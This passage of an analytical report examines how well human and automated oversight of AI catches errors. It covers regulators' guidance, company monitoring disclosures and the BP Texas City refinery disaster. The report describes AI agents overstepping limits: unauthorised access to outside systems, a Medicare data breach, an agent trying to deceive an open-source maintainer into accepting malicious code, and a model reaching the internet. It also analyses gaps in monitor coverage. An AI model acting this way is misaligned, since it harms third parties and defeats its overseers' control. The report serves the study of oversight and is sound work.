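An auditor could check these in an afternoon by looking at a training record and a screen, but a team could meet all three and still catch hardly any errors. Anthropic's testers could reject any command the coding agent proposed, yet they approved 86% of the dangerous ones. A longer checklist would help only to a point. Langer and colleagues note that auditors could keep adding items forever, such as particular skills or a maximum shift length. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible.

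In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare several designs, such as different ways of explaining the AI's output, to see which helps overseers most.

Such tests are expensive, mainly because they require people who know how to design and interpret experiments. The results may not carry over to other kinds of work, since a safety driver has to stay alert for hours, while someone who reviews loan applications may need training in ethical reasoning. Nobody has settled how often to repeat a test, although a software update or a change of staff could make the old result obsolete.

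Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running a test when a checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but it would miss teams that pass the checklist easily and still review badly. It would be better to give every team the checklist, then test the teams with the highest stakes and a random sample of the rest.

The tests could be fairly small if they are only meant to find very poor oversight. Suppose an auditor plants 20 errors and a team has to catch at least 12. If each catch is independent, a team that catches 80% of errors on average will pass about 99% of the time. A team that catches 40% will pass about 6% of the time, and one that catches 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, will almost never pass. The auditor would also have to include good outputs and set a limit on false alarms.

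The non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs. In one example, an AI system that manages insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot the mistake and enter the right one. The deployer would use the mode before launch and in staff training, then analyse how people responded.

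AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because one in live use could cause real harm. That worry is sensible for insulin, but reviewers who know they are in a test may be unusually alert. Airports and the American breast-screening study could plant errors in live work because they prevented the errors from having any effect. AESIA's list of suggested documents includes manuals for the forced-error mode but no record of how the reviewers scored, so an organisation could have every suggested document without ever having calculated a detection rate.

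### When human involvement counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Whether an organisation may use automated processing for decisions with such effects can therefore depend on whether a human is really involved.

Under guidelines that European data-protection regulators revised in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the computer's result without having any actual influence on it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has similarly warned that decisions may count as automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

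In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a loan. This can be true even when a person at the lender formally makes the loan decision.

These tests assess a person's influence on decisions, which is closer to performance than what Article 14(4) requires. But they set no minimum, and a person can influence decisions without improving them. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If officers chose the other 5% at random, their influence didn't make the decisions better.

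The EDPS sets a higher standard in its 2025 TechDispatch, which defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" oversight as involvement with a tangible positive effect on outcomes. An organisation would need to measure the quality and outcomes of its decisions to know whether its oversight met either definition. The EDPS says the document is not a legal interpretation, so regulators cannot simply enforce these definitions.

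To check oversight, it mainly recommends regular external audits. Auditors should examine how much reviewers depend on the system, whether they should judge a case before seeing the system's answer, and whether they have enough time and information. They should also check whether the workplace encourages people to challenge the system. Simulated anomalies can help keep reviewers alert and show how ready they are to intervene.

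If there are too many decisions to review individually, the EDPS suggests reviewing a representative sample, with more scrutiny for cases that are risky or in which the system has low confidence. An organisation that does this has to adjust its results. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 decisions are high-risk, and reviewers check 200 of these and 200 of the rest. They find 20 errors among the high-risk decisions and two among the others. The raw error rate is 22 out of 400, or 5.5%, but the estimate for all 10,000 decisions is:

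0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

The EDPS also warns that sampled decisions are reviewed only after they have taken effect, and that people whose cases are not in the sample may never learn of an error.

The document ends with a call for standard frameworks and metrics for how well human oversight performs. The EDPS also presents the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", or designing oversight on the assumption that overseers can fail. Under his proposal, organisations would, among other things, disclose whether their oversight is genuine or symbolic and share the results of tests on it.

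### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they can do harm. In his view, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security. This helps agencies justify flawed or controversial algorithms and lets agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

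The EDPS shares the second concern and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. Some of its recommendations were unsafe or incorrect. According to the EDPS, the system's makers relied on doctors to catch such errors, but many lacked the time or the understanding to challenge it.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

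His first step is too pessimistic as a general rule. The hotline staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, and the Moscow radiologists were right on every sampled scan that the AI got wrong. But his proposal doesn't depend on oversight always failing. If oversight works in some places and fails in others, an agency has good reason to check whether it works in its own plan before relying on reviewers.

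The proposal also has drawbacks. A delay leaves the old way of deciding in place, which may be worse than using the algorithm with imperfect oversight. Evidence gathered before the launch can also go out of date when the software changes. An agency could reduce both problems by testing its staff on past cases before the launch and repeating a smaller test after each major update.

The case for flexible rules is that no single standard fits every kind of oversight. Article 14 requires measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A detection rate that is reasonable for spotting tumours might make no sense for judging job applicants, where experts may disagree about what counts as an error. Organisations could also meet a fixed target by planting easy errors. Langer and colleagues worry about unduly burdening organisations, but also point out that vague rules create uncertainty,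 especially for small businesses without a compliance department.

These are good reasons not to set one minimum detection rate for everyone, but much weaker reasons not to require any measurement. Article 15 already allows a flexible level of accuracy and requires that level to be declared. A similar duty for oversight could let each organisation choose a suitable test, as long as it disclosed the method, the false-alarm rate and the types of error used. The duty would have to fall on deployers of high-risk systems, because a provider can't know how well its customers' staff will perform. Small deployers could share test cases or use a set supplied by the provider.

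### Rules that require performance data

The law can require tests of people, as it does in airport security. Under EU Implementing Regulation 2015/1998 on aviation security, staff who operate X-ray equipment must have regular training and testing in recognising threats. One option is at least six hours of this every six months, in a classroom or on a computer. Another is on-the-job training with threat image projection. Employers must record the test results and give them to the screener, and can consider them when the screener's certificate comes up for renewal.

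This is possible because there is little dispute about the right answer when, for example, a bag contains a gun. Screeners also perform the same task thousands of times, and software can add threats to the images without putting a weapon on a plane.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires performance data on content moderation, a task with less certain answers. Online platforms, except small ones, must regularly publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. Very large platforms must break these down by official EU language. As in the AI Act, the duty to report accuracy covers automated tools but not human moderators.

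But platforms must also report how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed. These figures can include mistakes by people. They exist because the Act gives users a right to complain and platforms already record huge numbers of moderation decisions.

Reversals are an incomplete measure of errors. If a platform removes 100,000 posts, users complain about 5,000 removals and the platform reverses 1,000 of them, it has reversed 20% of the disputed removals and 1% of all removals. Neither figure is the error rate, because many users don't complain and the platform may wrongly reject some complaints.

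The right answer is less clear in hiring than in baggage screening, and there are fewer decisions than in content moderation, but employers could still plant some clear errors to test recruiters. For example, an employer could change an AI's summary to say wrongly that an applicant lacks a required licence, then see whether the recruiter checks the CV. The employer would have to intercept the result before anyone rejected a real applicant.

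## What do leading AI companies report about their own oversight?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a good deal about how they oversee the AI agents they use internally. These agents write code and run experiments, and some help build their own successors. Most of the figures cover how much work the agents do, which safeguards exist, or how fast staff should react. Outsiders still can't work out what share of the agents' harmful actions the companies catch.

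### The research that Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take, instead of collaborating with a person who makes them. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself does, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic explained its methods so that other developers could measure the same things.

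The 26% figure covers one side of the oversight gap, the amount of oversight needed. If the total amount of research, Claude's error rate and the supervisors' detection rate had all stayed the same between February and August, supervisors would have missed at least 26 times as many errors in Claude-led work in August as in February. To prevent that increase, supervisors who missed, for example, 26% of the errors in February would have had to miss no more than 1% in August.

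The phrase "under human supervision" is a structure indicator, because it describes an arrangement and doesn't show how closely anyone checked the work. The estimate also relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. It is too high if those models exaggerated Claude's contribution, and too low if they credited people with decisions that those people had approved with little scrutiny.

Anthropic has also reported that the share of agent sessions spent managing and checking other agents rose from 10% to 22% in six months. That means the number of other sessions for each managing or checking session fell from nine to about three and a half, so the typical agent may now get much more supervision. But the figure combines managing with checking, and an agent that assigns tasks to ten others hasn't necessarily looked at their work. As a process indicator, the figure also doesn't show how many problems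 the checks found, missed or passed on to a person.

People at Anthropic can't read everything their AI agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. At that ratio, an employee who only supervised could spend ten minutes on each hour of an agent's work. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents, so in five hours of a 40-hour week they could read about a quarter of it. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees instead build tools that make the agents' work easier to see, and monitor whole pipelines of agents. That may well be a better use of their time, but these figures don't measure whether it works.

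The company's figures on delays are also ambiguous. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. This figure combines time when an employee is carefully reading an agent's plan with time when the employee is away, such as at lunch. If managers treated all of this time as waste, they could speed up the work by removing the careful reading. The 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's coding experiment doesn't show how carefully its researchers read, because the experiment used hired testers.

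### What METR could check

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its February report. Its argument is partly about the models themselves, for example that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and partly about safeguards. Anthropic thinks it "likely" that the safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is both pervasive and unknown.

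In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

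Jurkovic and colleagues agree that risk is low, but they attribute this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, so their agreement is not evidence of good oversight. That reason for low risk also weakens as models improve. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

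The October reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude, because they had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic and OpenAI test their automated monitors with made-up records of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports how often the monitors flag these records, but not how many get through later filters and reach a person. If monitors flagged 90%, filters discarded a third of those and reviewers recognised 80% of the rest, the published 90% would be accurate but the whole system would catch only 48%. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't use what the companies have published to assess how effective either system is overall.

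Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review and did neither. It sent feedback, and METR made minor changes that did not affect its conclusions. By then, the reviewers' access arrangements had already changed. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

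Giving evaluators better access doesn't always give the public better evidence. For the November assessment, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what it shows.

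An evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal systems could draw a random sample of agent sessions, judge them without seeing what the company's monitors or staff had concluded, and compare the two sets of judgements. That would give a detection rate, and publishing it should reveal very little that would help a competitor.

### How quickly OpenAI can stop a job

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Its strongest models also test the containment continually.

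The 35 seconds cover only the last step of a response. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave targets for the earlier steps. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, a dangerous job runs for an hour and 35 seconds after the monitoring flags it. The halt accounts for about 1% of that time, so cutting it to ten seconds would barely shorten the total.

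The rule for serious alerts is sensible because it makes staff justify continuing rather than stopping. OpenAI could also use it to report how many alerts staff cleared in time, how many led to a pause, and how many of those pauses proved unnecessary. The August post gives the targets but not how often OpenAI meets them.

How much a monitor catches also depends on how much of the activity it covers. Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. A monitor that detects 95% of the harmful actions in the activity it covers, but covers only 80% of the activity, catches at most 76% of them if the harmful actions are spread evenly. OpenAI has since extended the coverage. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, which indicates how much effort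 goes into monitoring but not how many harmful actions it catches.

The continual containment tests are closer to a measure of performance, because each attempt either succeeds or fails. OpenAI could publish the number of attempts, how many succeeded, and how many of the successes its monitoring detected. A long run of failed attempts could mean either that the containment is strong or that the tests are weak. OpenAI could check which by planting a known weakness in an isolated copy of the system and seeing whether the testing models find it.

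In August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Both pauses show that OpenAI can stop its own work, which is evidence of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. The second is also evidence that containment had failed, which makes it one of the few outcome indicators OpenAI has disclosed.

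By contrast, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* deals mainly with structure. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats a full safety case (an evidence-based argument about risk) as a goal. A count of completed documents would show little about oversight. The number of runs OpenAI stopped or changed because of them would be more informative.

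### Time to detection and time to notification

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That delay combines time to detection, which runs from the harmful action until someone responsible for the AI notices it, and time to notification, which runs from then until the affected party hears about it.

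The months of the breach and the notification don't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI detected the breach and how much came after. If OpenAI detected it in June, its monitoring was quick but it took months to notify the affected party, which calls for a rule about who must contact that party and by when. If OpenAI detected it in September, notification was quick but detection took months, which calls for better monitoring. The affected party cares most about the total delay, because it can't investigate or protect itself until it knows about the breach.

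Detection can take much longer than a halt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of them by July. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. The first scan missed it because it did not include that set of transcripts, so this too was a problem of coverage.

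Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but four incidents make a small test. A search that finds four out of four could still miss up to 53% of such incidents, at 95% confidence, by the method Peh and colleagues use for small numbers of catches. Anthropic also knew about these four incidents when it began the search.

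A company can calculate time to detection only for the incidents it has found. The January incident would have been missing from Anthropic's average in July and would have made it much worse in August, although the company had just become better at searching. Incident counts have the same problem. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The agents may have behaved better after June, or OpenAI may not yet have found or finished investigating the later cases.

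The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, gives a more complete timeline of an incident in its own tests. Agents acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. A security alert about unusual network traffic came on the morning of 28 July, so detection took up to three days. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. It is now introducing one.

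### What one catch can show

AISI asked the agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the conditions were unlike ordinary use. AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test across ten runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and tried to deceive the maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer rejected the code.

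This catch shows that a person can stop a capable agent that is trying to mislead them. The maintainer had the authority to refuse. Good habits also helped, since a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. But one success is almost no evidence of a detection rate. A reviewer who caught one error out of one could still be missing up to 95% of errors, at 95% confidence.

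The maintainer's catch is also weak evidence about reviewers inside AI companies. The maintainer had good reason to be suspicious of a proposal from strangers, but an employee who has reviewed hundreds of harmless changes from the company's own agent has much less reason to be. AISI had also not assigned the maintainer to watch its agents, so the catch reflects well on the open-source project but doesn't show how well AISI's staff review what agents do. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

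The report gives the number of runs, which company disclosures often omit, as well as the number of incidents. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are not reliable estimates of the models' normal rates of misbehaviour, because some runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by permitted means. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and reused material that earlier ones had left online.

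### Which figures can an outsider compare?

Few of these figures are comparable as they stand, though some could become so with shared definitions:

| Figure | Kind of indicator | Between companies | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | Need for oversight | Only with the same rating method | Yes, if one model rates both old and new work |
| Share of sessions spent managing and checking agents | Process | Only if a "session" means the same thing | Yes, but it measures activity |
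| Safety documentation before training | Structure | Yes, as a yes-or-no question | Hardly, once everyone has it |
| Time from halt order to stop | Process | Yes, with the same drill | Yes |
| Time from action to detection | Process | Only after equally thorough searches | Only if the search stays the same |
| Time from detection to notification | Process | Yes | Yes |
| Number of serious incidents | Outcome | No, without the amount of use and the depth of the search | Only with both of these |

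Time to halt is the easiest measure to standardise. OpenAI's 35 seconds and AISI's hour aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts from when someone gives the order to halt, while AISI counted from an alert that staff still had to investigate. A fair comparison would time both from the same kind of alert, without warning staff in advance, until the last affected job had ended.

Time to notification is harder to manipulate than the other figures, because the affected party knows when it was notified. The company still controls the date it first noticed the action, so an outside evaluator would have to confirm that date from internal records. Even without it, an outsider can compare the total time from the action to the notification, as in the Medicare case.

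Figures on the amount of AI work are becoming more common, and readers could easily mistake them for figures on oversight. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the inputs, process and outputs of research, a grouping much like Donabedian's. The measures include how much staff use agents, how researchers spend their time and how many lines of code change, and a company could do well on all of them even if its reviewers caught nothing.

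Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics like its own three. If the same evaluators did this at a second company, using the same definitions, outsiders could compare the two without relying on either company's own account.

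## Why do organisations measure the model and not the oversight?

Testing a model is cheap, and a good score helps to sell it. Testing reviewers takes people and time, and the result may be embarrassing. These differences probably explain much of the imbalance, but organisations sometimes also ignore evidence about their safeguards that they already hold. Four explanations compete, and each predicts a different pattern:

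| Explanation | What we would expect to see if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| Cost | Organisations run cheap tests of oversight and skip expensive ones |
| Reward | Companies publish oversight results when the results help them |
| Compliance for show | Organisations set up whatever an inspector checks and avoid finding out whether it works |
| Ownership | Useful data exists, but nobody has the job of collecting it or acting on it |

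### Cost and repeatability

Once someone has written a benchmark's questions and answers, a computer can run it on any number of models. Tests of the people who review AI output are harder to reuse. A set of mammograms with known cancers is no use for testing recruiters, and even two hospitals may need different cases if their AI systems make different mistakes.

The National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), a record of a June 2024 workshop, includes several comments on this question. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University called cost a significant barrier to evaluation. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research observed that people usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what is most important. Lawmakers may do the same. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy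 & Technology said that advocates who asked why the law left out disability were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates its proposed measures for feasibility and sensitivity. Sensitivity here means how risky it would be for a company to share the result, and has nothing to do with *d'*. Some of the ratings are:

| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
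|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research benchmarks | High | Low |
| Staff opinions on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Comparison of AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Time researchers spend on each activity, including review | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Retrospectives on defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Survey of AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |

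Retrospectives are difficult partly because someone has to decide what counts as a defect, which is harder for a scientific paper than for code. People and AI often write parts of the same document, so a company may also need a system that tracks who wrote what. Two companies could get different results just because one counts a quick glance as a review and the other counts only a detailed audit.

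The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measured costs, and they aren't entirely consistent. The paper rates the feasibility of the survey on high-stakes decisions as low to moderate, yet lists the survey among the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight.

The paper's ratings do little to show whether organisations neglect a measure because it is hard to collect or because they gain little from reporting it, since the easiest measures tend to be the safest to share. The number of AI researchers a company employs is an exception. Personnel departments already keep this figure, so the paper rates its feasibility as moderate to high, but it gives sensitivity the same rating. The paper suggests that outsiders estimate the number from public sources, which would hardly be necessary if companies readily published it. Human uplift trials are the opposite exception. They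 are harder to run because they require human participants, yet they are already an accepted part of AI safety testing.

A rough calculation suggests that cost is a bigger obstacle for small firms. If a specialist needs an hour, at $100, to prepare each planted error, the 246 errors needed to estimate the detection rate fairly precisely would cost $24,600. That is about 2% of the review budget for a company that spends $1.2 million a year on reviewers, but 82% for a small firm that spends $30,000 on one part-time reviewer.

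Cost is therefore a good explanation for why small organisations lack precise detection rates, but a weaker one for large organisations. It also doesn't explain why anyone would skip a rough check. At the same price, ten planted errors would cost $1,000 and could still expose very bad reviewing. Timing an emergency stop can be even cheaper, but most of the European professionals in ISACA's poll did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system.

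### What companies gain from a good score

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* expects companies to share strong benchmark results voluntarily for marketing and recruiting, while weak results may go unreported. A retrospective offers less to advertise. If it found many defects in work that people had already reviewed, it could raise doubts about the company's safety. Even a finding that people working with AI clearly outperformed AI alone could undermine the claims of a company selling agents that work without supervision.

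A poor score may also create legal risk. If a hospital's own test shows that its reviewers miss half of the AI's errors, and the hospital changes nothing, an injured patient's lawyer would want to see the results, and a court could require the hospital to hand them over. At the National Academies workshop, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that stakeholders and regulators may understand fairness differently, and that the potential legal implications can thwart some assessment work. But a hospital that relies on its reviewers for years without testing them may also look negligent. One that finds a problem and fixes it should be in a stronger position than one that ignores the problem or never tests for it.

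Apart from this legal risk, incentives are a better explanation for why companies don't publish results than for why they don't run tests. A company that fears embarrassment can run the test and keep the result private.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers looks like a good example of a company measuring oversight because it benefits from the result. Anthropic published a very poor score for human review in the same post that announced its automated replacement as the default. Anthropic had also warned of "approval fatigue" in its March article about building the replacement, and in both cases weak human review was an argument for the company's product.

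This is only one company and one product. A company that plans to remove a safeguard also has a good safety reason to test it first and show its customers the result. We can't tell which motive mattered more without knowing whether Anthropic would have published the experiment if the testers had beaten the classifier. The low score was also not very embarrassing for Anthropic, because the testers were hired to stand in for customers and were not the company's own reviewers. The case does show that a large developer can afford to test people when it has a reason to.

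Another of Anthropic's disclosures fits the reward explanation badly. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's August risk report revealed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. That disclosure seems unlikely to help sales, but it concerns a gap in an automated safeguard, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would publish a poor score for its own staff.

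### Compliance for show

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because regulators, customers or professional bodies expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. If the formal structure gets in the way of daily work, the organisation can keep both by separating them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They also argued that such organisations avoid close inspection and evaluation because it would reveal the separation. An employer in this position would appoint a human reviewer but avoid testing them.

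Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling in 2012. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't follow it. For example, staff approve cases unopened even though the policy requires them to read each file. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the rule faithfully, but doing so does little to achieve its goal. A reviewer might read every file and still be unable to recognise the AI's mistakes.

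Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). As audits spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems were supposed to control. Such an audit can certify that procedures exist without showing that they achieve anything. Checklists based on Article 14 encourage this kind of audit.

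As Langer and colleagues warn, the rules for AI leave organisations plenty of room to comply only for show. Doing so would be easy, but that isn't evidence that it is common.

Local Law 144 requires a company to post a summary of its bias audit on its website and to tell job seekers that it uses an AI tool. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told the National Academies workshop that many companies post no audit, and that job seekers would struggle to understand the ones that exist. Audits that job seekers can't follow look like compliance for show, but missing audits don't, because a company that cared only about appearances would have posted one. Weak enforcement is a simpler explanation for the missing audits, and some companies may believe that the law doesn't cover their tools.

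The theory is also hard to test from outside. An employer that trusts its reviewers and has never thought of testing them looks like one that avoids testing them on purpose. Evidence that managers discouraged reviewers from doing their job, as some did in Poland's employment service, supports the theory more strongly than the absence of a detection rate.

### Nobody's job

A team that builds a model usually has scores to improve and a budget for improving them. Responsibility for human review is often divided among more people. The product team may design the approval screen, while lawyers decide when the company needs a reviewer, the risk department lists the reviewer as a safeguard, and operations managers set the workload. Each could reasonably assume that someone else knows how many errors the reviewer catches.

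Diane Staheli of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told the National Academies workshop that AI evaluation needs someone to take responsibility for the process and direct the work. She supported including evaluation in project estimates, but said its scope is currently hard to predict. Daniel Ho of Stanford wanted evaluation to be mandatory in every budget during design and development. Metcalf pointed out that smaller organisations may not have the capacity for a dedicated responsible-AI team.

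These are a few experts' views on AI evaluation in general, so they are weak evidence about human reviewers. ISACA's worldwide poll, in which 20% of respondents did not know how humans oversee AI decisions at their organisation, is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. Researchers could test it by asking product, legal, risk and operations managers at the same company who is responsible for knowing the detection rate. If each named a different department, unclear ownership would be a serious part of the problem.

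### The refinery with the good injury rate

Much better evidence exists about an older industry, oil refining. On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how it happened. While restarting a processing unit, operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system displayed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm had failed. The liquid overflowed, escaped through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which ignited at 1:20 p.m. All the dead were in or near office trailers close to the stack.

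BP had mostly been measuring personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips and falls that usually hurt one worker at a time. It should have focused more on process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. BP relied mainly on the injury rate, the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers each year. This rate counted a death as one injury, so it would have fallen at a refinery that had one more death but two fewer broken wrists.

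In July 2004, Texas City managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the site had its "best ever" injury rate. Four months earlier, a pipe had ruptured and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage, and in May a contractor had died in a fall. Their presentation included a plan to improve compliance with workplace safety rules, but no plan to address the site's worsening process safety.

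At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker panel, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel was not asked to find the cause of the explosion. The Board investigated that, and named inadequate measurement of safety as one of several underlying causes, alongside cost-cutting and failure to invest.

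Texas City supports some of the four explanations better than others:

- **Cost.** The price of collecting data was not the main obstacle. The unit's vent stack had already had eight serious releases of flammable material, and most of its restarts had produced high liquid levels in the tower. Neither BP nor the previous owner investigated them. Acting on bad results would have been expensive, though, and BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% in 1999.
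- **Reward.** Safety goals and rewards at the site focused on personal safety. After the 2004 fire, an internal investigation found that the workplace's incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes, and that "bad news is not encouraged."
- **Compliance for show.** Staff ticked off safety requirements that they had not met. The Baker panel found that BP's audits concentrated on whether the legally required systems were in place, and apparently didn't check whether those systems delivered the desired safety.
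- **Ownership.** BP had no senior leader dedicated to process safety in its refining business, and no board member responsible for checking its programmes to prevent major accidents. As reports moved up the company, managers combined the figures, so senior executives no longer saw separate results for each refinery.

Texas City also suggests a fifth explanation, an honest mistake. BP had improved personal safety, and its managers took the accurate figure showing this as evidence about something it did not measure. The US workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. An organisation could make the same mistake by treating a model's high accuracy as evidence that reviewers would catch its remaining errors.

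### What the oil industry measured next

The Baker panel recommended that BP adopt both leading and lagging indicators of process safety, and help develop a common set for the industry. A lagging indicator counts harm or failures that have already happened, such as fires and leaks. A leading indicator measures whether safeguards are in good order before such events, such as the share of critical alarms that pass inspection.

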